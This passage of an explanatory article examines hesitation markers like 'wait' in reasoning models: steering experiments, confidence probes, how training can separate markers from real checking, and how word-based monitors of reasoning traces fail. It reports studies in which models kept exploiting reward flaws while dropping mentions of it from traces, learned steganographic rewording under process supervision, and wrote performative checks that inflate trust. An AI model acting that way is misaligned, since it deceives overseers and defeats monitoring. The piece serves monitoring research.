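Adding many of the features that promote "wait" soon made the model write "WaitWait" over and over, and subtracting them made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues guess that these features contribute to the word itself, but they couldn't tell whether the features also trigger any kind of reasoning. The features that lower the probability of "wait" had more varied effects. In different examples, the model went back to the original problem, kept repeating that it didn't know, or brought up unrelated facts. Some features pushed the model towards a final answer when adjusted in one direction and towards further reasoning when adjusted in the other.

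The features most closely tied to the word "wait" weren't generally the ones that redirected the reasoning. Some text written under features that lower the word's probability still opens with "Wait".

A single prompt is weak evidence, so the researchers also steered with four of the features on 100 MATH500 problems, 81 of which the model had originally solved.

| Feature's effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Change in median length |
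|---|---|---|
| Lowers | 84% | +28% |
| Lowers | 81% | +39% |
| Lowers | 79% | +21% |
| Raises | 61% | +45% |

With 100 problems, only the drop to 61% is clearly more than chance. The other three features made the traces longer without a clear effect on accuracy, so changing the course of reasoning doesn't necessarily improve it.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) raises a broader doubt about such features. Sparse autoencoders extract features from one model, as crosscoders do from two. The study examined features more active in reasoning text than in other text. Adding typical cue words to text without reasoning could activate these features, and paraphrasing reasoning text without changing its meaning could switch them off. Many supposed reasoning features therefore seem to respond to wording. Troitskii and colleagues chose their features by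 their effect on a particular word, which makes it even more likely that some relate to the word rather than to reasoning.

### A direction for reflection

In a simpler method, researchers average the activations where the model reflects, average them where it doesn't, and take the difference, without breaking them down into features. This gives a single direction, which they can add to or subtract from the activations while the model writes. Zhao and colleagues found their direction for ignored checks in the same way.

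The result depends on which places in the text the researchers compare. *From Emergence to Control* compares tokens just before "wait", often full stops, with the same tokens in places where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. This is a good design because the two groups can't differ merely in which token the model has just read. The two groups' activations formed separate clusters in a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters.

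They also did so in the Qwen2.5 base model it was built on. On its own, the base model wrote a listed reflection word in only 0.6% of its responses to MATH500 problems. When the researchers gave it the distilled model's reasoning up to just before a "wait", it did so in 18.6%. They conclude that the ability to reflect is already present before reasoning training. But the reasoning they supplied was in DeepSeek's conversational style, so the base model may partly have been continuing that style.

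Adding the direction raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 from 44.8% to 56.8% and doubled the length of its responses. Appending "wait" made responses even longer but raised accuracy only to 46.0%, so adding the direction therefore does more than insert a word. In the distilled 7B model, which already reflects a lot, adding the direction made responses 2.5 times as long and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Subtracting it made responses 32% shorter and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

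The researchers also found that the direction is quite different from the embedding of "wait", the vector that represents the word when the model reads it. They take this to mean that the direction captures something deeper than the word. That doesn't follow, because the later layers could still turn the direction into a higher probability of writing "wait".

Yan and colleagues sorted paragraphs by keywords, then built their direction from the first token of each one. If a reflective paragraph opens with "Wait", its first token is the marker, so the direction may partly encode that word. When a language model labeled the paragraphs instead, the resulting direction was similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 would mean identical directions). This makes errors in the keyword labels less of a concern, but both sets of reflective paragraphs probably contain many that open with the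 same words, so both directions may partly encode those words.

They also tested whether the direction carries information about correctness. They measured how far the activations at the end of each trace pointed along it in every layer, then trained a classifier on these values to predict whether the answer was right. The AUROC was 0.85 for a distilled 14B model and 0.77 for a distilled 8B model, compared with 0.72 and 0.74 for a classifier that used the final layer's activations. For QwQ-32B it was only 0.56, close to guessing. Token entropy was also somewhat higher just before a reflection than in other steps. Both results suggest reflection is related to uncertainty, at least in the distilled models.

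Subtracting the direction at the start of each paragraph shortened the 14B model's solutions to grade-school problems by 43% and left accuracy almost unchanged. On MATH500, the 8B model's accuracy fell by 3.2 points on problems it usually solved, 6.8 on those it solved 50% to 80% of the time, and 0.2 on those it usually failed. Reflection may matter most on problems the model solves only some of the time, although that group had only 41 problems.

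Under this steering, two smaller models wrote 75% to 85% fewer tokens in reflective steps and 34% to 44% fewer in other steps. But the researchers identified reflective steps by keyword, so a model that kept checking its work without saying "wait" would also have shown a drop.

Any direction of this kind may contain more than reflection. *Reflection Steering* (2026) estimates the activity shared by reflective and ordinary reasoning steps and removes it from the direction before steering. The paper claims that this removes one source of overlap, but not that it isolates reflection completely.

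### Confidence and the next word

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that hesitation markers depend on an internal state. It examines three 32-billion-parameter models at the points where they propose an answer. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace, although about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer. After a proposal in the middle of a trace, the next word was a marker such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" at least half the time. After the last proposal, the next word was a marker about 2% of the time or less. Part of this contrast is true by definition, since a proposal is the last one only if the model doesn't make another.

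At each proposal, the researchers added the text "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the model's rating. They used the average difference in activations between high and low ratings as a confidence direction, without using any marker words to build it. Adding this direction at the last token of a proposal made a hesitation marker 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to come next, and subtracting it made one 36 to 42 points more likely.

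For comparison, they built a second direction from the difference between final and earlier proposals. It changed the probability of a marker about as much but had far less effect on the confidence ratings. When they translated the directions into words, the second one corresponded to "But" and "However", while one model's confidence direction ran from "questionable" to "flawless". So there seem to be at least two ways to make "Wait" more likely, and only one changes the model's stated confidence much.

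Changing the text was much less effective. Replacing a proposal with a more confidently worded one barely changed the probability of a marker in two of the models and lowered it slightly in the third.

Cheng and colleagues point out that steering can change a behaviour through a direction the model normally relies on less heavily. Without steering, activations along the confidence direction were correlated with the probability of a marker in all three models. These activations were also correlated with whether a proposal was the last one in two of the models (0.49 and 0.64), but that correlation was zero in the distilled DeepSeek model. Traces also sometimes end with the model writing that it has spent long enough and will go with its current answer.

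Some of the hesitation was useful. When the researchers raised confidence slightly from the first token on, traces were 8% to 20% shorter, but one model's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%.

Internal signs of self-correction can also appear before the words that mark it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers used steering to push a model off topic, and the model sometimes corrected itself. Features associated with self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text, before any correction appeared, as in ordinary responses. Features associated with backtracking rose during the correction and peaked shortly afterwards. A monitor that waits for a marker would react late in such a case, though the disturbance was artificial and the timing is an average over 146 episodes.

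### Whole responses and particular words

The twofold difference that Boppana and colleagues found is between whole responses. R1's overall rate was 0.038 turning points per step, which implies that the always-confident traces contained about 28% of all steps and 15% of all turning points. A monitor that treated every turning point as a sign that the probe's confidence was below 90% somewhere in that trace would be right about 85% of the time, compared with 72% for a monitor that picked steps at random. Neither figure shows whether anything changed at the step itself. The classifier that Yan and colleagues trained has the same limit, because it uses activations from the end of the trace to judge the whole answer.

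Cheng and colleagues measured the probability of a marker at a specific token and changed it by changing the activations there, which brings their evidence closer to the level of the individual word. Their results show that low confidence makes "Wait" more likely, but they don't establish that low confidence caused any particular "Wait". It could also come from the features behind "WaitWait" or from a habit of double-checking copied from training data. In R1's Python trace, the probe's reading shifted at the same time as the correction in the text, but a reader with only the text could not have confirmed this.

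## How training can separate markers from reasoning

Even if low confidence makes a model more likely to write "Wait", further training can break the connection. Decoupling means that a marker and the process it used to accompany sometimes occur without each other. "Wait" loses precision as a sign of checking when the model writes it without checking, and loses recall when the model checks without writing it. Training could cause decoupling in at least five ways: imitation, rewards for correct answers, pressure for brevity, rewards or penalties on the words themselves, and changes to the style of final answers. Researchers have observed some of these effects but only argued for others.

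### Imitation

A model that learns from another model's traces is trained to give each token in them a higher probability. The loss for a token with probability p is −log₂ p, and the model can reduce it by learning how often a common word appears. Suppose 15% of paragraphs in the traces open with "Wait", and the model initially gives the word a probability of 0.1%. Its average loss for predicting whether a paragraph opens with "Wait" is about 1.5 bits. If it learns to give the word a probability of 15% at the start of every paragraph, the loss falls to 0.6 bits, although the model has not learned when the word is appropriate.

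In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what a student model learns from reasoning traces. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from a preview version of QwQ-32B, then repeated the training with altered traces. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
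| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Half the marker words removed | 65.9% |
| All marker words removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| 67% of steps swapped for steps from other traces | 52.0% |

(The paper gives 56.7% for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

The student kept most of its improvement when the traces contained no marker words. Removing only 20% of the markers gave a score of 62.3%, slightly worse than removing all of them, so differences of a few points may be noise. It's unclear whether the researchers deleted only the words or the sentences that contained them.

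Deleting steps had the opposite effect. After training on traces with 67% of the steps deleted, the student still wrote about 13 markers per thousand tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 11 after training on unaltered traces, but it was no more accurate than the original model. Its responses were about half as long, which may have contributed to the low score.

After a model was trained on reasoning traces with shuffled steps, over 92% of its responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. This is a clear case of markers appearing without the reasoning they usually signal, but the training data had the same flaw. The researchers had divided the original traces mainly at points where the model backtracked or checked its work, so a randomly chosen step would often open with a marker. The experiment shows that a model can copy markers without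 the reasoning, but not that ordinary traces lead it to do so.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) provides some evidence that ordinary training can separate markers from reasoning, at least temporarily. After 20 steps of imitation training, a model's accuracy on a programming benchmark fell from 37.5% to 14.8%, while its outputs became 19 times as long. Words such as "wait" and "mistake", which the original model hadn't used, appeared in some of its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Later versions were more accurate and wrote less. The model trained on only about 1,000 of R1's traces rarely wrote "wait" shortly before a jump in the answer's probability, and its training may have stopped at a similar stage.

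Like Kou and colleagues, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found "wait" far more often after training on traces than after reinforcement learning alone. The paper suggests that a model trained on traces explores alternatives more actively. That may be true, but given the experiments with deleted and shuffled steps, the frequency of such words is weak evidence for it.

### Rewards for correct answers

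DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives an attempt with reward R an advantage of (R − mean)/(standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the same question. If two of four attempts are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the same uniform reward in reinforcement learning on verifiable answers generally. So if a correct solution to the pencil problem ends with "Wait, let me check: 174 plus 30 is 204, good", training reinforces "Wait" along with the multiplication.

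This kind of training doesn't necessarily fill traces with idle words. A word with no effect on correctness should be about equally common in right and wrong attempts at the same question, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel out. Because the reward favors neither adding nor dropping the word, a habit copied from earlier training can survive. A check that used to catch errors can also become idle as the model makes fewer of them.

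Liu and colleagues identified a more systematic pressure in GRPO, which divides each attempt's contribution by its length. With an advantage of −1, each token in a wrong answer gets −0.001 if the answer has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00025 if it has 4,000. This favours longer wrong answers, so a stuck model might learn to write more rounds of "Wait" and "Alternatively" even if they don't help it find its mistake. When they removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting progressively longer. They measured length, so the effect on markers is only an inference.

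Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, measured how much performative text remains after training on correctness alone. They made a model answer after each step and labelled every step after the first correct answer as performative. They then trained a probe to recognise such steps from the model's activations. The probe rated 26.7% of the trained model's traces on 131 programming problems as performative, but only 0.6% of its traces on grade-school mathematics. Performative text can therefore survive this kind of training, though these figures can't show whether the training produced it.

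### Pressure for brevity

Many developers penalise long responses to reduce computing costs. In most of the experiments, checking seems to have declined along with the markers. A model could, however, shorten "Wait, 7 times 12 is 84, not 74" to "7 × 12 = 84", which keeps the correction and drops the marker. If models generally did this, markers would become rarer while checking continued.

*PACE* (2026) used one language model to label the steps of AIME solutions while training another to write less. Reflection fell from 18.5% to 13.6% of the labelled behaviour, and verification fell from 14.0% to 9.8%. *AALC* (2025) also used a language model to find reasoning behaviours that have no telltale words. All four behaviours it tracked, including backtracking and verification, became less frequent as outputs got shorter. Both papers conclude that the lost steps were mostly redundant.

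*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) comes closest to supporting the idea that models keep checking their work as marker words become rarer. As a small distilled model learned to write less, it used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often per token. Backtracking dropped from over 30% of labelled behaviours to just above 10%, while verification's share stayed about the same. But the number of checks can fall even if their share doesn't. If a trace goes from 40 labelled behaviours to 16 and a quarter of them are checks both times, the number of checks falls from 10 to 4. Later in training, the marker words became more common again while responses stayed short, so a monitor with a fixed threshold for these words could have given different results at different points in the run.

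The effect also depends on how hard the problems are. In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct answers and a reward for short ones. They measured the average distance between the words "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". Dividing response length by this distance gives a rough number of markers per response.

| | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after |
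|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 1,344 | 420 | 10,460 | 8,050 |
| Tokens between markers | 105 | 814 | 85 | 99 |
| Markers per response | 13 | 0.5 | 123 | 81 |
| Accuracy | 91.7% | 86.0% | 48.3% | 50.0% |

On the easy GSM8K problems, the markers almost disappeared and accuracy fell by nearly six points, so the model probably lost some useful checks as well. On AIME, the markers stayed nearly as dense as before. Deng and colleagues think this is because the model needs reflection to get hard problems right.

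A length penalty doesn't necessarily remove performative text, either. When Parekh and Goyal added one to training on programming problems, traces became 8% shorter, but the share rated performative rose from 26.7% to 37.4%. They conclude that the penalty made the problem worse. However, the margins of error overlap, and pairwise comparisons by a language model showed about the same amount of padding with and without the penalty.

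*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that a length penalty could make a model skip important reasoning steps in its trace. But in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), letting a small model write longer responses during training made its traces less monitorable in most subjects, and tighter limits made them more monitorable. A shorter trace can evidently be more informative even if it contains fewer markers.

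### Rewards and penalties on the words themselves

Suppose a model checks its work in 400 of every 1,000 steps and writes "wait" in 360 of those checks, and nowhere else. The word then has a recall of 90%. Suppose each trace has ten steps, and the four checks in it raise the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 80%. The developer now gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.01 for each "wait". The model's average reward depends on how it responds:

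- If it changes nothing, it gets 0.80 − 0.036 = 0.764.
- If it stops checking, it gets 0.70.
- If it keeps checking but writes "wait" in only 10% of the checks, it gets 0.80 − 0.004 = 0.796.

The last option earns the highest reward, so training will tend towards it. The model still checks 400 steps in every 1,000, but only 40 of the checks contain "wait", so recall falls from 90% to 10%. An observer who assumed that 90% of checks still contained "wait" would estimate that the model checked only 44 steps. If the checks had no effect on accuracy, however, the model could drop them along with the word without losing reward.

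*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* uses a penalty of this kind. A wrong answer gets 0, and a right one gets 1 − α₁f(markers) − α₂f(length), where f rises from 0 to 1 as the marker count or length goes from far below to far above the average for correct responses. The two weights sum to 0.2, and α₁ is 0.05 for up to 40 markers, 0.10 for up to 80 and 0.15 above that. A right answer of average length with 90 markers therefore gets about 0.84 if that count is two standard deviations above average.

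With both penalties, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 53% less and its average accuracy rose by 5.8 points. With only the marker penalty, it wrote 30% less and gained 5.6 points. The paper concludes from the falling marker counts that the model had dropped unnecessary reflection. But the reward penalised those counts, which would also fall if the model had merely stopped writing "wait", as in the example.

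The change in length is better evidence. Markers made up only about 1% of tokens in the untrained model that Deng and colleagues used, so deleting them couldn't account for a 30% drop in response length. Training on correct answers alone also left that model's average length almost unchanged. The marker penalty therefore probably removed whole reflections as well as marker words, and since accuracy rose, many of those reflections were probably useless. Testing whether the remaining checks also lost their markers would require identifying checks before and after training without relying on the markers.

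By contrast, Deng and colleagues rewarded markers to stop the length reward from eliminating reflection. Their reward is min(0, D/D₀.₂ − 1), where D is the density of markers in a response and D₀.₂ is the density that 20% of training responses fall below. If D₀.₂ is 8 per thousand tokens, a response with 4 per thousand receives a reward of −0.5. The model could avoid this penalty by adding a few empty "wait"s, which would reduce the word's precision. Once the density reaches D₀.₂, more markers don't increase the reward.

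With this reward and a revised length reward, accuracy on GSM8K was 92.7% instead of 86.0%. This suggests that at least some of the markers accompanied useful work. But the responses were about twice as long, and the extra room for calculation may explain part of the improvement.

### Training against a monitor

A developer can also penalise whatever a monitor flags in a trace. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that cheated on tasks by exploiting flaws in the reward. They found that training against the monitor could remove statements about cheating from the traces while the cheating continued. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, later found that penalising listed strings can lead a model to express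 the same content in other words without changing how it solves the task.

These studies examine the content of traces rather than discourse markers. But markers should be even easier to remove, since a model can leave out "wait" and still have all the information it needs for the next step.

More recent methods try to reward the reasoning process instead of the words. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) rewards reflections that judge the previous step correctly, propose a valid fix and check something specific. A "Wait, that's right" that follows a mistake and checks nothing would score badly on all three.

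Parekh and Goyal used their probe during training to withhold the reward from correct answers whose traces it rated as too performative. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't change the activations except by writing different text. The share of performative traces on programming problems fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A separate language model, which didn't see the probe's ratings, judged 73 of 100 traces faithful, up from 49. The probe still recognised performative text after training, so in this case the model doesn't seem to have learned to hide it.

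The effect on accuracy is less clear. The paper reports a rise from 30% to 37%, but this compares the best results during training. In the final test, the model trained with the probe solved 24 of the 131 problems, and the model trained without it solved 28.

### Spillover from final answers

A developer can affect traces without scoring them. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually write both the trace and the final answer, so training the answer to look good may change the trace too. For example, users may prefer answers without "hmm" or "wait", and training that makes those words less likely in answers may also make them less likely in traces.

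Korbak and colleagues also describe two less direct ways training can affect a model's reasoning trace. If human raters can see the trace, it may influence the preferences used to train a reward model. If developers repeatedly read traces to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, they may end up favouring models whose traces don't reveal the flaws.

This argument rests on how models work and how companies train them, not on experimental results. It is plausible for markers in particular because a model that stops writing "hmm" in its trace may perform just as well, in which case training would not push it to restore the word.

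### Keeping traces out of the reward

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, written by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere in a personal capacity, recommends that developers measure how monitorable their models' traces are, publish the results and take them into account when deciding how to train a model. It doesn't call for an absolute ban on training traces directly. It suggests that a developer might reasonably use such training if it greatly improved a model's alignment and made its traces only slightly harder to monitor.

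OpenAI lists monitoring traces as one of several layers in its safety approach. But keeping traces out of the reward is difficult, even for companies that intend to do it. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. It was at least the second such incident at the company.

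OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded traces during reinforcement learning. After investigating, it concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well the models could be monitored. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

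Someone using a monitor therefore can't tell from a developer's intentions alone whether training has put pressure on a model's traces. Even if the developer followed those intentions perfectly, imitation, correctness rewards and spillover would still affect the traces.

### What has to stay in the text

A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning outside the trace. It computes each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. It can use results from earlier tokens, but information in a late layer can get back to an early layer only through the text the model writes. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the trace.

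The pencil problem is probably too short for this limit to matter, since a capable model could solve it without writing anything down. But if a model couldn't calculate 17 × 12 − 30 in one step, it would have to write something that carried the intermediate result, such as "204", though it would never have to write "Wait".

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to reason in writing on some tasks and its tendency to do so. Discourse markers depend on the tendency, even when a task requires written reasoning. That requirement also doesn't guarantee that the text will be easy to understand or include everything a monitor is looking for. A model could write out a long calculation while the reason for doing it stayed in its activations.

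## Monitors that rely on marker words

A monitor that searches for "wait" relies on the model using that word, but a model can stop using it without getting worse at its task. How much this matters depends on the monitor, since some tools use the word only to decide when to run a better test, while others treat it as the result.

### Stopping a trace at "Wait"

DEER uses markers to decide when to run a better test. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, designed it to end a trace once the answer has settled. It works as follows:

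1. The model writes its trace until it produces "Wait".
2. A program replaces "Wait" with a request for the final answer, and the model gives a trial answer.
3. The program averages the probabilities of the tokens in the trial answer and treats the result as the model's confidence.
4. If the confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.95, the program ends the trace and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise it deletes the trial answer and the model carries on reasoning.

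In the pencil problem, DEER would prompt the model for an answer at the start of sentence 5, just before the correction. Suppose the model answers 164 with probabilities of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.98 for the three digits. The average is 0.89, so the model continues and corrects its mistake. If the middle digit had a probability of 0.93, the average would be 0.97, and DEER would stop the trace with the wrong answer.

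A missing marker only delays the next test, and an unnecessary one only adds a short trial answer. A model that never writes "wait" would never stop early, which would waste tokens but do no other harm.

On four distilled DeepSeek models, DEER shortened outputs by about 30% to 43% and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The 2026 version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks, on which DEER shortened outputs by 19.1% to 80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%.

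Some of the gains in the first version probably come from a weak baseline. Without DEER, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 56.7% of AIME 2024 problems, while a distilled DeepSeek model of that size scored 77.8% in the study that appended "Wait" to complete responses. Yang and colleagues limited responses to 16,384 tokens and always chose the most probable token. In one of their examples, the unmodified model kept checking its work and never answered, so stopping early could turn a failure into a correct answer.

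In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested DEER with limits of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and counted the tokens in the trial answers. Under these conditions, DEER saved 28% of tokens with a 0.5-point drop in accuracy and 33% with a 2.0-point drop, which is still worthwhile for many uses.

The choice of marker also affects accuracy and length. When Yang and colleagues had DEER prompt a 14-billion-parameter model for trial answers at "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, but the reduction in length fell from 43% to 31%. "Alternatively" is rarer, so the model had reasoned for longer before each trial answer. DEER did less well with QwQ-32B, which made three additional errors and sometimes kept reasoning after DEER had inserted the token that should end the trace.

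*LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trial answer with a probe. When the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively", the probe reads the activations from three layers and estimates whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped there. The paper reports 40% to 65% fewer tokens on GSM8K with the same or better accuracy.

The LYNX paper also claims a statistical guarantee on how often LYNX stops too early, but the published formula doesn't provide one. The formula sets the threshold using only the calibration markers where stopping was safe. At a setting of 90%, LYNX would stop at about 90% of such markers, but nothing limits how often it stops at unsafe ones. For example, if LYNX stopped at 90 of 100 safe markers and 40 of 100 unsafe ones, 31% of its stops would be premature.

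### Stopping without markers

Other tools stop traces early without waiting for a marker. Boppana and colleagues used their probe to save up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond with similar accuracy. Razaviyayn and Feizi (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, track how confidence in trial answers changes and report savings of 25% to 50%. Xiang, Ji and colleagues, in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, argue that existing methods rely mostly on unreliable handcrafted indicators.

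A plain token limit is the obvious baseline for all these tools. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, compared limits with a trained stopping rule on 15 combinations of model and task. A limit chosen for each combination saved 20.5% of tokens on average, and the trained rule saved 22.7%. The rule did better on free-form mathematics with Qwen3 models and worse on MMLU-Pro. By contrast, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that stopping on a probe's confidence gave 87.4% accuracy, against about 82.5% for a fixed cut-off that used a similar number of tokens.

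The absence of markers is a poor reason to stop a model's reasoning early. Mo and colleagues asked a distilled DeepSeek model for a trial answer every 64 tokens and looked for the first point where three in a row agreed and contained no hedging marker such as "wait" or "but". They found such a point in 1,477 of 1,500 traces, but the answer there was right only 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the model finished its traces. In one trace, the model gave 37 as its answer ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. Asking for an answer forces the model to produce one, even if it hasn't settled on anything.

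### Counting reflection during training

Developers also count marker words to track a model's behaviour during training, as DeepSeek did with its ten reflective words. *SRPO* (2025) counts a response as an "aha response" if it contains any pattern from a list that includes "but" and "maybe". *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) uses more explicit phrases, such as "my mistake" and "let me start over", and acknowledges that its list isn't exhaustive.

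Counting responses that contain a marker word, instead of counting each occurrence, makes the result depend heavily on length. If each paragraph has a 5% chance of containing "but", about 40% of ten-paragraph responses will contain it, compared with 87% of forty-paragraph responses. Training that only lengthened responses from ten to forty paragraphs would more than double the number of "aha responses".

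A model's count of marker words can also fall to zero while its accuracy improves. Kou and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 512 traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", and it then wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word disappeared from a sample of about 3 million tokens. The experiment doesn't show whether the model still checked its work using different words.

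### Accepting answers by their wording

SELFDOUBT, the word-based classifier by Pandey and colleagues, decides from the text whether to accept a model's answer. It accepts the answer immediately if the trace contains no hedging words. Otherwise, it combines the ratio of hedging to checking words with the model's stated confidence, and accepts the answer if the combined score is above average for that model. It refers the remaining answers to, for instance, a person or a stronger model.

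The whole procedure accepted 71% of answers, and 89.7% of these were right. Out of 1,000 questions, it would accept about 710 answers, 73 of them wrong. That error rate could be acceptable for a study aid but not for medication doses.

The paper also reports a corrected accuracy of 99.4% for traces without hedging words, up from the raw 96.1%. Pandey and colleagues examined the 54 apparent errors and decided that only 8 were real mistakes. Most of the others came from faulty answer keys, formatting differences or ambiguous questions. But faulty keys can also cause wrong answers to be marked correct, and the correction covers only the apparent errors, so it can only raise the accuracy.

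### Choosing what a reviewer reads

A person who can't read every trace in full could use markers to choose which passages to read. Suppose a set of traces contains 1,000 steps, of which 30 change the answer. Markers appear in 24 of those 30 steps and in 97 of the other 970.

| | Changes the answer | Doesn't change it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| No marker | 6 | 873 | 879 |

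Recall is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and precision is 24 out of 121, or about 20%. Although about four out of five marked steps are false alarms, the markers are still useful for choosing what to read. A reviewer who read 121 randomly chosen steps would find between three and four changes on average, while one who read the marked steps would find 24.

The same numbers don't show that unmarked steps are safe to skip. Less than 1% of unmarked steps change the answer, but those few steps account for a fifth of all the changes. If the 1,000 steps came from ten traces with three changes each, and the unmarked changes were spread at random, a reviewer who skipped the unmarked steps would miss at least one change in about half of the traces.

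So the method is useful for finding examples of a model changing its plan, but not for certifying that a trace contains no hidden changes. The 80% recall in this example is also optimistic. In the binary-digits transcript, searching for "wait" found only 38% of the sentences that GPT-4o labelled as uncertainty.

### Four risks

The most obvious risk is that a monitor will miss reasoning that contains no markers. A model can correct itself in plain sentences, as one often did when researchers banned the words. Longer lists help only with phrases that someone has thought to include. Kou and colleagues point out that the published word lists for SELFDOUBT don't include "wait", even though SELFDOUBT builds them partly from each model's traces.

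Visible self-doubt can falsely reassure readers, who may trust an answer more because the model seems to have checked it several times. Some of this text is performative. In an example from Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, a Qwen model solved a problem about ice-cream flavours and then checked its answer 13 times, often after "But wait", without ever changing it. The first one or two checks might have been worthwhile, but the later ones added very little evidence. Liu and colleagues likewise found that R1-Zero's reflective responses were often no more accurate than its others.

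A word-based score can make this problem worse. SELFDOUBT's ratio of hedging to checking words is 6 for a trace with six hedges and no checking words. If the model adds "let me check" five times without checking anything, the ratio falls to 1 (assuming each phrase counts once), and the answer looks more reliable. Penalizing hedging words during training could have a similar effect.

A monitor can lose its calibration when the model changes. During the reinforcement learning of OLMo-3 that Kou and colleagues studied, the share of "wait"s followed by a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. A search for "Wait," with the comma would have found most uses before training and missed most afterwards. In openPangu-Embedded-7B, the rate of "wait" fell from 1.41 to 0.44 per thousand tokens between versions 1 and 1.1, while accuracy on MATH500 rose from 91.8% to 95.8%.

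The trained OLMo-3 model's use of "wait" also varied with the temperature setting, from about 12 times per thousand tokens at 1.0 to 76.5 times at 0.6. Training doesn't always affect the word's value as an error signal, which barely changed when reinforcement learning followed training on written traces. Kou and colleagues planned to test whether recalibrated monitors outperform ones that read "wait" literally, but they didn't run that comparison.

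Calibration can also fail on a new task. Dong and colleagues set stopping rules so that no more than 5% of questions would go from right to wrong, then used them on other benchmarks. That share exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 pairs of benchmarks. Recalibrating on the new benchmark fixed this in every pair. These rules use trial answers instead of markers, but there is no obvious reason why counts of marker words would transfer better.

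The last risk is that a monitor may be reading a summary of the trace, in which the summariser may have added a "perhaps" or dropped a "wait". Pandey and colleagues treat Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash as models whose providers show customers only a summary. People who run open models such as gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.8-27B themselves can read the raw text.

Summaries contained no hedging words 35.4% of the time, compared with 17.7% for raw traces. The gap may come from differences between the models, but summarisers that remove hesitation would also produce it. Gemini's summaries almost always contained hedging words, so Pandey and colleagues had too few examples without them to calibrate automatic acceptance reliably, and they turned it off for that model.

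Summaries can still be informative. Claude's answers were right 98.1% of the time when the summary had no hedging words. But a company could change its summariser without changing the model, and that would change the monitor's error rate.

### Word frequencies against a language model

The best evidence for word-based monitors comes from nine tasks that Ivanova and colleagues published in 2026 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They wanted tasks where having a language model read the trace isn't enough.

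They compared GPT-5.2, as the reader, with several kinds of probe and a word-frequency classifier. The classifier uses TF-IDF, which gives a word a high weight if it is frequent in one text but rare in the others, and learns which weights go with which outcome. It uses the whole vocabulary, so its results aren't specifically about discourse markers.

For most tasks, the score is the share of positive cases a method identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it identifies. A perfect method scores 1, a coin flip scores 0.25, and a method that always gives the same answer scores 0. The researchers also tested every method on unfamiliar data. For example, they trained some classifiers on chemistry questions and ethical dilemmas, then tested them on mathematics puzzles.

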